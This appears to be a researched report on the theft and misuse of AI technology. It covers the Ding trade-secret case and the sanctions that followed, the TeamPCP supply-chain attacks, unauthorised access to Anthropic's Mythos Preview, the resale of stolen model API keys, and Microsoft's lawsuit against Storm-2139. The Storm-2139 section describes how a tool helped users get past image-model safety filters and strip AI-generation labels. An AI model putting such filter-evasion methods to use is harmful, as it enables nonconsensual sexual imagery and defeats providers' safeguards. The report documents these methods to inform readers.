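Chhabria's questions at the hearings focused on timing. The jury had heard that Ding stole the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but most evidence of his interest in the Chinese state dated from that autumn or later. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to find beyond reasonable doubt that Ding already had this intention when he uploaded the files.

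Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government, and that the later evidence showed him carrying out the plan. This required the jury to infer a great deal, because another start-up was recruiting Ding in the summer of 2022 and he did not found Zhisuan until the following year.

Prosecutors also pointed to Ding's December 2023 download, which came after the investor presentations. They argued that it was part of one continuing crime, with the same secrets and the same goal. Chhabria doubted this because Ding had completed the theft by April. He also told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

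On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Daily Journal's *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) identifies timing as a central lesson of the ruling.

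Prosecutors have had stronger evidence in other espionage cases. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer convicted in California in 2009, had received letters from Chinese aviation officials asking for specific technical information. Such letters can show that a thief knew at the time whom he was helping. The law does not require such evidence, but without it prosecutors must infer the thief's intention from his later conduct.

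They could argue for a broader reading, in which anyone who steals designs to build an AI supercomputer in China must know that the government will benefit, because it wants such machines built domestically. That reasoning would turn almost any theft for a Chinese AI company into espionage, leaving little of the distinction Congress made between the two offences. Chhabria's ruling preserves that distinction, but it makes espionage hard to prove against people who steal first and seek state support afterwards.

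### The sentence and the appeals

In early September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. Other engineers have received fairly short terms for similar crimes. Anthony Levandowski, whose downloads started the dispute between Waymo and Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in 2020 after admitting one count of trade secret theft, and President Trump pardoned him before he served it. If the espionage convictions had survived, the maximum sentence would have been much higher, but Chhabria would still have had wide discretion to go below it.

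The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors usually can't appeal an acquittal, because the constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. They can in this case because the jury had already convicted Ding, so an appeals court could restore its verdict without another trial.

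The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the standard for such an appeal as demanding, but much of that burden falls on Ding, because the appeals court will examine the evidence afresh, in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and ask whether any reasonable jury could have convicted him. The December download is the greater difficulty for prosecutors. An appeals court cannot restore a conviction on a theory the jury never heard, so prosecutors may have to show that Ding had the required intention by April 2023.

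### Sanctions on Ding's company and its backers

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It acted under the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which became law in January 2023. The Act requires the President to report regularly to Congress on foreign people and organisations that:

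- knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
- gave significant financial, material or technological support for such a theft
- belong to, or act for, someone the President has identified on either of those grounds

The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States, or have materially contributed to one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains. Once the President identifies an organisation, the government must impose at least five of the sanctions listed in the Act, according to JD Supra.

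The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus had supported it with seed money in exchange for a stake. The department listed the other three targets, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of the funds owned, because of their ties to MiraclePlus, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

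None of these grounds requires a foreign government to have ordered the theft or benefited from it. The State Department could therefore punish Ding's company and its backers without establishing a link between Ding and the Chinese state, which a judge had found unproven two months earlier. The department did have to find a significant threat to the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's description of the theft as feeble. But it made that assessment itself and did not have to persuade a jury.

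This Act also has a date limit: it covers only thefts committed on or after 5 January 2023. More than half of Ding's copying period had passed by then, so the Act could cover only the uploads of early 2023 and possibly the download that December. The case against MiraclePlus is harder to fit to those dates. Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that Zhisuan appeared on the Chinese company register only on 17 October 2023, six months after the main uploads had ended. Money that arrived later could not have helped Ding make the uploads, though it could have helped him profit from them.

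The sanctions also do not establish that MiraclePlus knew of the theft. The Act uses the word "knowingly" for those who take part in a theft or benefit from it, but not for those who support one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that the department did not find that MiraclePlus had taken anything from Google. Ding advertised his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied, which might have led a careful investor to ask questions. But engineers routinely mention their former employers when raising money, so the investor would not necessarily have realized that he had copied the documents.

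The government had used the Act only once before. In February 2026 it sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two of his companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Zelenyuk's main company, Operation Zero, buys and sells tools for breaking into computers, and the government accused it of trading in the stolen secrets themselves. MiraclePlus and the other four were the first Chinese targets sanctioned under the Act, and MiraclePlus was the first investor.

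### What the sanctions do

The sanctions freeze the five entities' assets within American jurisdiction and restrict their foreign-exchange and banking transactions, according to EconoTimes. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury Department gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but allowed no such period for Zhisuan.

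Accounts differ on whether the sanctions freeze assets. The Treasury put all five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which VOA Chinese describes as a list for targeted measures that do not block assets. Huxiu and EconoTimes say the measures include an asset freeze, which is one of the options in the Act.

The direct effect on MiraclePlus may still be small. Huxiu says that the government listed only MiraclePlus's yuan funds, and funds that raise and spend yuan in China have little reason to keep money in the United States. Investors in its dollar funds, which are not listed, may decide that the association is too risky. Chinese start-ups can still legally accept MiraclePlus's yuan, but American customers or investors could become reluctant to deal with them. Companies in China that cut ties to satisfy the US government also face a risk at home, because Chinese law forbids them to carry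 out discriminatory foreign sanctions.

### The replies from China

According to TMTPost's *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*, MiraclePlus denied the central allegation on 20 October, saying that it had not invested in Zhisuan. It also said that the American authorities had not contacted it before imposing the sanctions and that it was trying to get them lifted.

China's company register supports the denial, since it lists Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder and shows no change since the company was founded. But Huxiu reports that the American court file contains an agreement under which MiraclePlus was to invest 5.026 million yuan, or about $700,000. Both documents could be accurate if the parties signed the agreement but never completed the investment. In that case the State Department would be wrong to say that MiraclePlus had provided money in exchange for a stake, although it might still argue that the incubator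 had helped Ding by presenting his company to investors.

No court has settled the question. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial, so it had no chance there to dispute the evidence about its investment. In a criminal case against MiraclePlus, prosecutors would have had to prove their account beyond reasonable doubt, whereas under sanctions the company has the burden of getting itself removed from the list.

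China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It said the country's AI achievements came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News.

Huxiu warns that other Chinese investors could face the same treatment, because every incubator gives founders seed money and a place on stage. An investor can ask a former Google engineer whether he took documents with him and require a written promise that he did not. Ding gave Google such an assurance in December 2023, days before he downloaded the files.

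## Criminal groups stealing code and training data: the TeamPCP attacks of 2026

TeamPCP is a loose group of criminal hackers that broke into companies in 2026 through free software that the companies' programmers use. Unlike Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li, who copied files that their jobs allowed them to open, TeamPCP had to steal passwords and digital keys from people with access. The attacks reached OpenAI, the French AI company Mistral, and Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading AI companies. The thieves claim to have taken much more than these companies have confirmed.

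### How the March attacks worked

Most modern programs rely on open-source software, which others write and share for free. Programmers download it from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and many companies' systems fetch new versions automatically. An attacker who can publish a malicious update under a trusted name may reach everyone who installs it.

In March 2026 TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers reach more than 100 language models through a single connection. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write that they think the altered Trivy gave the attackers the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. By their account, LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy as a safety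 check without specifying a fixed version, and kept the passwords where Trivy could read them.

On 24 March the attackers used them to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The added code searched each computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and AI models, and sent them to the attackers. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. According to the security firm SOCRadar, several other AI development tools install it as a component. Victims had to delete the poisoned version and also replace every key the code could have read.

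Dholakia and Jaff say that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS England Digital, which runs technology for the English health service, lists PyPI's block almost three hours after the upload. According to SOCRadar, an analysis published in August found that the exposure began before the 40-minute window.

Forty minutes was long enough to reach many organisations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month. That averages about 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes, though some of those would have been older, clean versions.

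The security firm CloudSEK later estimated that the LiteLLM attack had exposed keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. Australian police gave a lower figure for TeamPCP's whole campaign: potentially more than 1,000 organisations, over half a million stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. These are estimates of how many organisations may have lost keys or data, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many the thieves later robbed.

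### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023 and valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. On 31 March, Mercor became the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach of its systems, according to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a bulletin from the SANS security institute.

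By then Lapsus$, an older extortion group known for tricking people into giving up their passwords, had said it held about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman reports that the group listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen login to Mercor's private network.

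Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. It said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much.

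The Next Web reports the 4 terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but attributes the breakdown of that data to court filings and the thieves' claims. The filings may not be independent evidence. On 1 April, a woman in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor on behalf of more than 40,000 people whose personal data she says it failed to protect. She filed it the day after Mercor's announcement, so the complaint probably relied on what was already public.

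### Why one supplier holds several rivals' methods

An AI company that orders specialised training data has to tell the supplier something about how it trains its models. To make a model better at tax law, for example, it has to specify what kinds of question to write, which answers to reject and how to score the rest. Those instructions show where the company thinks its model is weak and how it is trying to improve it. If a supplier has several such customers, a thief can steal all their instructions in one break-in and compare them.

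The Next Web, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, says the Mercor breach may have exposed the criteria for selecting data, the rules for labelling it, and training strategies. A competitor may find these more useful than the data itself, because it can use them to guide the production of new data. The compartmentalisation that RAND's experts recommended can't protect what a company has to send to a contractor.

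Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. The Next Web also reports inquiries at Anthropic and Google, though Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Outsiders reportedly used details from the stolen data to find Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. However, there is no public evidence that a competitor has trained a model with methods taken from Mercor.

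### OpenAI's two devices

In May the attackers used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which security researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. It steals the credentials of programmers who publish open-source software, then uses them to add copies of itself to that software. When other programmers install the infected versions, the worm steals their credentials too.

On 11 May the worm spread through TanStack, a set of free components for building websites. TanStack said that the attackers had manipulated its automated release system to gain permission to publish, without stealing any staff passwords. Risky Bulletin's *Shai-Hulud goes open-source* reports that the worm then reached almost 400 software packages.

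The TanStack attack also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attackers gained access to a limited number of internal code repositories, which store a project's source code and its history. According to the company, they took only "limited credential material" and no code. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached customer data or production systems, or that anyone had misused the stolen credentials.

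The repositories also held the certificates that users' computers use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June.

OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificates in April, after one of its automated systems downloaded a version of Axios, another open-source component, that a suspected North Korean group had tampered with. OpenAI then began adding protections, including a rule against installing software published too recently. The two devices hit in May had not yet received these protections, which OpenAI says would have stopped the download. The same protections would therefore have worked against both a criminal group and a state-linked one.

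### Mistral's repositories

Mistral AI's *Security advisories* (2026) records that the worm put malicious code into Mistral packages that outside developers use to connect their programs to the company's models. The worm also infected a Mistral developer's device. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mistral had found no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure.

A forum account using TeamPCP's name then offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories, some 5 gigabytes in all, for $25,000. The seller promised to deal with only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if none came forward within a week. The seller also offered to destroy its copies if Mistral paid.

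Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the post contained no samples or technical proof. The post listed repository names that suggested code for fine-tuning and running models and testing chatbot security, as well as work for particular customers. It is hard to judge the code's value from repository names alone, even plausible ones.

Mistral later acknowledged that the attackers had reached some of its code. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reports that the company described the repositories as non-critical. *TeamPCP Steals 5GB of Mistral AI Source Code via Supply Chain Attack*, a summary by Bansal, adds that Mistral said its core repositories, hosted services, user data and research environments were unaffected. Mistral has not publicly confirmed the figures of 450 repositories and 5 gigabytes. Outsiders would find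 it hard to check either those figures or the description of the code as non-critical, and the company has an obvious reason to play down a loss.

On 17 September a seller on a criminal forum claimed to have Mistral's full source code, in a post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Mistral denied any intrusion the next day (Baba Aissa, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, 2026). The company said that an investigation had found no evidence of a compromise, according to a news summary in Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media* (2026). Amir noted that the seller's samples resembled the code leaked in May, which supports Mistral's denial. The resemblance does not rule out a second theft, since a seller with newer code might still show older samples.

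### Steal first, choose the victims later

TeamPCP collects keys from everyone who installs a poisoned program and then looks for the ones worth using, so it does not need to pick its targets in advance. Investigators at the cloud security company Wiz found that the group ran software to check which stolen keys still worked. According to Hartman, the group began to explore the cloud account behind a key within 24 hours of confirming that the key worked. An AI company can therefore lose secrets to thieves who were not looking for AI technology.

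At a press conference in August, Australian police described three ways to profit from this access: sell it to another criminal group, copy the victim's data, or lock the victim's systems and demand a ransom (ramimac.me's transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). TeamPCP has also published victims' names on a leak site and threatened to release their data, according to the FBI's 2 July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026).

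TeamPCP has said publicly that it intends to work with extortion groups, and researchers at Wiz believe that Lapsus$ is one of its partners. A partnership would suit both groups, because TeamPCP has more stolen keys than it could easily exploit and Lapsus$ has long experience of pressuring victims. It is still unclear whether Lapsus$ used credentials supplied by TeamPCP to get into Mercor.

Once credentials circulate among criminals, they may also reach a government. Hartman points out that nobody had established how the suspected North Korean group obtained the credential it used to tamper with Axios. TeamPCP's malware had been collecting credentials of the same type, and the Axios attack came a week after the poisoning of LiteLLM. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

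The group appears to have motives besides money. The Hacker News reports that on computers located in Israel or Iran, the May malware had a one-in-six chance of playing loud audio and then deleting every file it could reach. Deleting files earns nothing and draws attention to a theft that would make more money if it stayed hidden. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity (2026), an investigative news site, that the group's motives seemed to "mix money, disruption, attention, and ideology."

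### What stolen AI code is worth

The seller asked $25,000 for about 450 repositories, or roughly $56 each, which is very low for the internal code of a leading AI company. There is no public evidence that anyone paid this price.

The most likely reason is that few buyers have the engineers and computing power to use the code. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone who only wants to run those models can do so legally and for free. An established competitor could make better use of the internal code but would risk a trade secret lawsuit.

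Buyers also have little reason to trust the seller, since they can't be sure that the code is complete or current, or that nobody else will receive a copy. The threat to publish after a week makes this worse, because nobody would pay much for an exclusive copy of something that may soon be free. If Mistral had paid, it would have had the same problem, because it could not have checked that the thieves had destroyed their copies.

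Keys are much easier to turn into money, since a thief can use a model at the owner's expense without understanding the technology or finding a buyer for it.

The price a thief can get is a poor measure of the damage to the owner. A competitor could learn from code that a criminal sold cheaply or gave away. The owner can also lose trade secret protection if the code is published.

### Why the group gave its worm away

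Two days after the TanStack attack, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP published the worm's source code on a criminal forum. Researchers at the security company Datadog found that the code almost exactly matched the real worm. Risky Bulletin cautions that a rival group could have posted the code under TeamPCP's name.

TeamPCP soon launched a contest for the largest supply-chain attack using the worm. KrebsOnSecurity and The Hacker News report a prize of $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero, while Risky Bulletin reports $10,000. The rules scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they compromised, which encouraged them to attack the most popular ones.

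The prize was small, but TeamPCP said it would pay much more for valuable finds. According to the security firm Dataminr, the group described the contest as a way to recruit people and said it intended to buy any worthwhile access that entrants obtained. Other hackers would then break in and take most of the risk of arrest.

Risky Bulletin suggests that TeamPCP may also have released the worm's code to make its own attacks harder to pick out among other people's, as the creator of the earlier malware Mirai did. Risky Bulletin doubts that this would work, because the group had already left traces in at least six supply-chain attacks. The recruitment explanation has better support because it is based on the group's own statements, but both motives could be true. Now that the code is public, investigators can no longer assume that TeamPCP is behind an attack that uses the worm.

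### Arrests

The Australian Federal Police and the FBI began parallel investigations in April, after security companies passed them information. On 26 August police arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. They face 14 charges between them, with maximum sentences totalling 56 years for the younger man and 26 for the older, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. The charges are allegations, and both men were due back in court on 18 September.

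The FBI calls the younger man the group's alleged leader. KrebsOnSecurity had interviewed him in July, after tracing him partly through nicknames and email addresses he had reused for years. He said he had earned about $20,000 in total and had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack. But he is charged with dealing with criminal proceeds worth at least 100,000 Australian dollars. Police estimate that victims' repair costs are in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

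If he did leave in March, somebody else ran the later attacks. Either way, the arrests may not stop the group. Austin Larsen of Google Threat Intelligence Group described it to KrebsOnSecurity as a "peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a gang with a single operator. The FBI says it is investigating other people in several countries.

The Australian police commander at the August press conference said it was rare to find hackers of this importance in Australia. Most of those his force pursues are in countries where it can't arrest them, so the government uses sanctions to disrupt their work. Suspects who live in a country that won't cooperate can avoid arrest whether they are criminals or spies.

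### Waiting periods and the second LiteLLM attack

Companies that distribute software have responded by slowing down automatic updates. In late July GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many programmers store their code, added a three-day delay to its tool for fetching new versions of components. TeamPCP had claimed in May to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories. The FBI recommends a longer delay, such as seven days.

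The delay works because researchers usually find poisoned software quickly. PyPI removed the March versions of LiteLLM within hours, so a system that waited three days would never have installed them. But a waiting period can also hold back urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them, and it doesn't stop thieves from using keys they already have.

It also does not protect the company whose software the attacker wants to poison. After March, LiteLLM replaced its exposed passwords, began to separate the parts of its release system, and planned a way for users to verify that a release was genuine. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged in its incident reports that its own system built, signed and published another malicious version on 21 October. Users could tell from the signature that the program came from LiteLLM, but not whether it was safe.

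An attacker whom LiteLLM has not identified took control of the company's code using a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff had noticed and removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Users downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before its removal. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins to Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to.

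## Using models without permission: Mythos Preview and the trade in stolen accounts

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because it considered it good enough at exploiting software flaws to enable dangerous cyberattacks. It offered the model only to selected organisations, to test and secure their own systems. The forum members used the model, but no report suggests that they took its weights or any code. Customers of a growing criminal trade also use models without permission, through access stolen from businesses.

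### How the forum got in

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). To find the model, the group guessed its location from Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in the breach of the training-data supplier Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

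If the members had to guess the address, the contractor probably had no instructions for using Mythos, but the login still worked. A predictable address does little harm when each login gives access only to the systems its owner needs.

Bloomberg's report, published on 21 April, cited a source who said the group had used Mythos regularly since the announcement and still had access. The source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

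The group avoided cyberattacks, reportedly to escape notice. It gave Mythos harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". By 22 April, at the start of the investigation, it said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

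### The least careful partner

Anthropic had offered Mythos to eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these organisations probably had access, and that unauthorised use "was bound to happen".

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of 48 organisations independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the first month, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 38%. In practice some partners are much more careless than others, and an outsider needs only one of them. The precautions taken by Anthropic and the careful partners do nothing to stop someone who gets in through a careless one.

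Access could leak through Anthropic's suppliers as well as through the partners it had chosen to help. The reported route ran through a company that Anthropic used to evaluate its models.

Anthropic could reduce the risk by admitting fewer organisations, but then fewer could use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Mozilla said in April that it had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic could instead give each partner logins with more limited access and monitor how they use the model, though a group that uses it without permission only to build websites may look like any other customer.

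Lindner also concluded that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. This doesn't follow, because the forum happened to have a member with a working login. But an intelligence service could recruit such a person, so the incident does suggest that a state could have got in the same way.

### How thieves collect and pool access

Most stolen access is to ordinary commercial models, and the provider bills the account's owner for the thief's use. A business that builds AI into its software usually identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that its programs send with each request. The provider checks the key, answers the request and charges the account.

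The way providers bill customers suits thieves, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Providers charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Many set no upper limit, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and send the bill later, so the owner may not notice the theft until the thief has run up huge charges.

Programmers often leave keys in public code by mistake, and thieves search for them. Thieves also get keys through phishing, malware that collects saved passwords, and poisoned software like the kind TeamPCP spread. Unit 42 warns that credentials from such supply-chain attacks could supply resellers for years. That depends on how many owners fail to cancel their stolen credentials.

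A developer's account with broad permissions is more useful to a thief than a single key, because the thief can create new keys, switch on more models, remove spending limits and turn off the alerts that would warn the owner. Sysdig, the security company that identified LLMjacking in 2024, reported that year in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* that attackers had at first used models already available in the victim's account, and then began trying to enable models themselves. Even a company that doesn't use AI can therefore receive an enormous bill for it. In several incidents that Google and Mandiant investigated in 2026, the victim had never turned on any AI service, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

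Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which criminals found AI servers that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet, checked that they worked and resold access to them. The company recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers it had set up. Because the targets were decoys, this figure indicates how actively criminals were searching but doesn't measure how many real businesses they stole from.

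Resellers then combine many keys behind one proxy, a service that receives each customer's request and forwards it under one of the stolen keys. Google's investigators call these services "LLM Mixers". A few free programs handle most of the technical tasks, including switching between keys and tracking what each customer owes. If an owner cancels one key, the proxy can use another, and customers may not notice.

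One attacker hid by creating and quickly deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud system. The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

### Prices and losses

Sugue reports that one reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and that a single victim company was charged almost $1 million. The reseller could charge so little because somebody else was paying for the computing. At the reseller's price, a legitimate business would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the victim's bill.

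Losses can also mount quickly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which resellers began using accidentally exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Google and Mandiant saw one attacker make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. The security company CrowdStrike recorded nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). The number of requests is only a rough guide to the cost, because a short question to a cheap model costs far less than a long task for an expensive one.

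In 2024 Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day. Two years later Google Threat Intelligence Group reported actual charges above that level. Both companies sell protection, and their figures often come from victims who lost enough to call in investigators, so the figures probably overstate the usual loss from a theft.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to prefer the trade in stolen AI access to cryptojacking, the use of hijacked computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually drains a victim's resources gradually, while stolen AI access can cost the victim far more in a few hours. Thieves can also readily find buyers for the access.

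### Who buys and who pays

Many buyers are developers who want a discount. Resellers advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, where Unit 42 found sellers offering several companies' models. Customers pay with credits that they buy anonymously. One advertisement offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, less than $5. Some buyers may not know that the access is stolen, and some resellers may not be using stolen keys.

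Other buyers can't get an account themselves. Sysdig found thieves selling access to people whom AI companies had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. Some companies also use resellers to collect answers for training competing models.

Criminals also buy access to carry out their own attacks. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if thieves can keep stealing other people's computing power. The owner of the stolen account then pays for an attack on a third party.

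Resellers can easily cheat their buyers, including developers looking for cheaper access. A reseller can send requests to a weaker model than the one the buyer paid for, or search the requests for passwords and business secrets.

The bill goes to the account's owner, who, according to Unit 42, has "very little recourse" to recover the money. A large company may be able to absorb the cost, but a small one could go bankrupt.

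Providers may have mixed incentives. They lose customers' trust when thieves abuse accounts, but they also get paid for the thieves' usage if they make customers pay the bill. Customers can protect themselves by setting a spending cap, limiting each key to certain models and using keys that expire quickly. A cap limits the loss even when nobody notices the thief, though it doesn't prevent theft.

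### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued to stop one group of resellers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that in late July 2024 the company discovered people using its customers' stolen keys to make images that it prohibits. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells the use of OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E.

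Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. According to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and customers used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Customers got a simple program for typing a description of the picture they wanted. The program sent the description to the group's proxy, which attached a stolen key, passed the request to Microsoft and returned the image. Customers did not need their own key or any programming skill.

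The program also helped them get round Microsoft's filters. It tried to stop the service from rewriting their descriptions into safer ones, and showed them when Microsoft had rejected a request so they could learn which wording worked. The proxy could also remove the hidden label that identified an image as AI-generated. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The case stayed sealed until mid-January (Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, 2025). Most of the people Microsoft later identified lived abroad, so it had to explain why the court had jurisdiction over them. It argued that the group used .org and .net web addresses, which organisations in Virginia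 administer, and saved images on a rented Amazon computer in the state.

The complaint combines seven claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The group entered protected computers without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | It used stolen keys to get past the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software |
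| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | It supplied other people with tools for doing this |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | It distributed harmful images with Microsoft's trademark in their hidden data |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | It ran an organised scheme of wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | It interfered with Microsoft's computers |
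| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | It used up funds in customers' accounts and so disrupted their contracts with Microsoft |

Microsoft relied on laws against break-ins, fraud and circumvention rather than claiming theft of trade secrets, because it accused the group of using its service, not of learning how the service worked. These claims avoid the problem that defeated xAI, which had to show what OpenAI knew about secret information and what OpenAI did with it.

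The copyright claims could also be expensive for the defendants. Microsoft said it was entitled to between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million on each of the two claims. Collecting that money from someone in Iran or Vietnam would be harder than winning the judgment.

### What the court allowed, and what followed

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The company also won early access to evidence and an order to preserve records at places that hosted parts of the network.

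After the seizure, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, apparently hoping to save themselves, emailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members. One sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and said the people behind it might be stealing millions of dollars' worth of service. Neither figure is well sourced, since the sender was anonymous and had a reason to shift blame.

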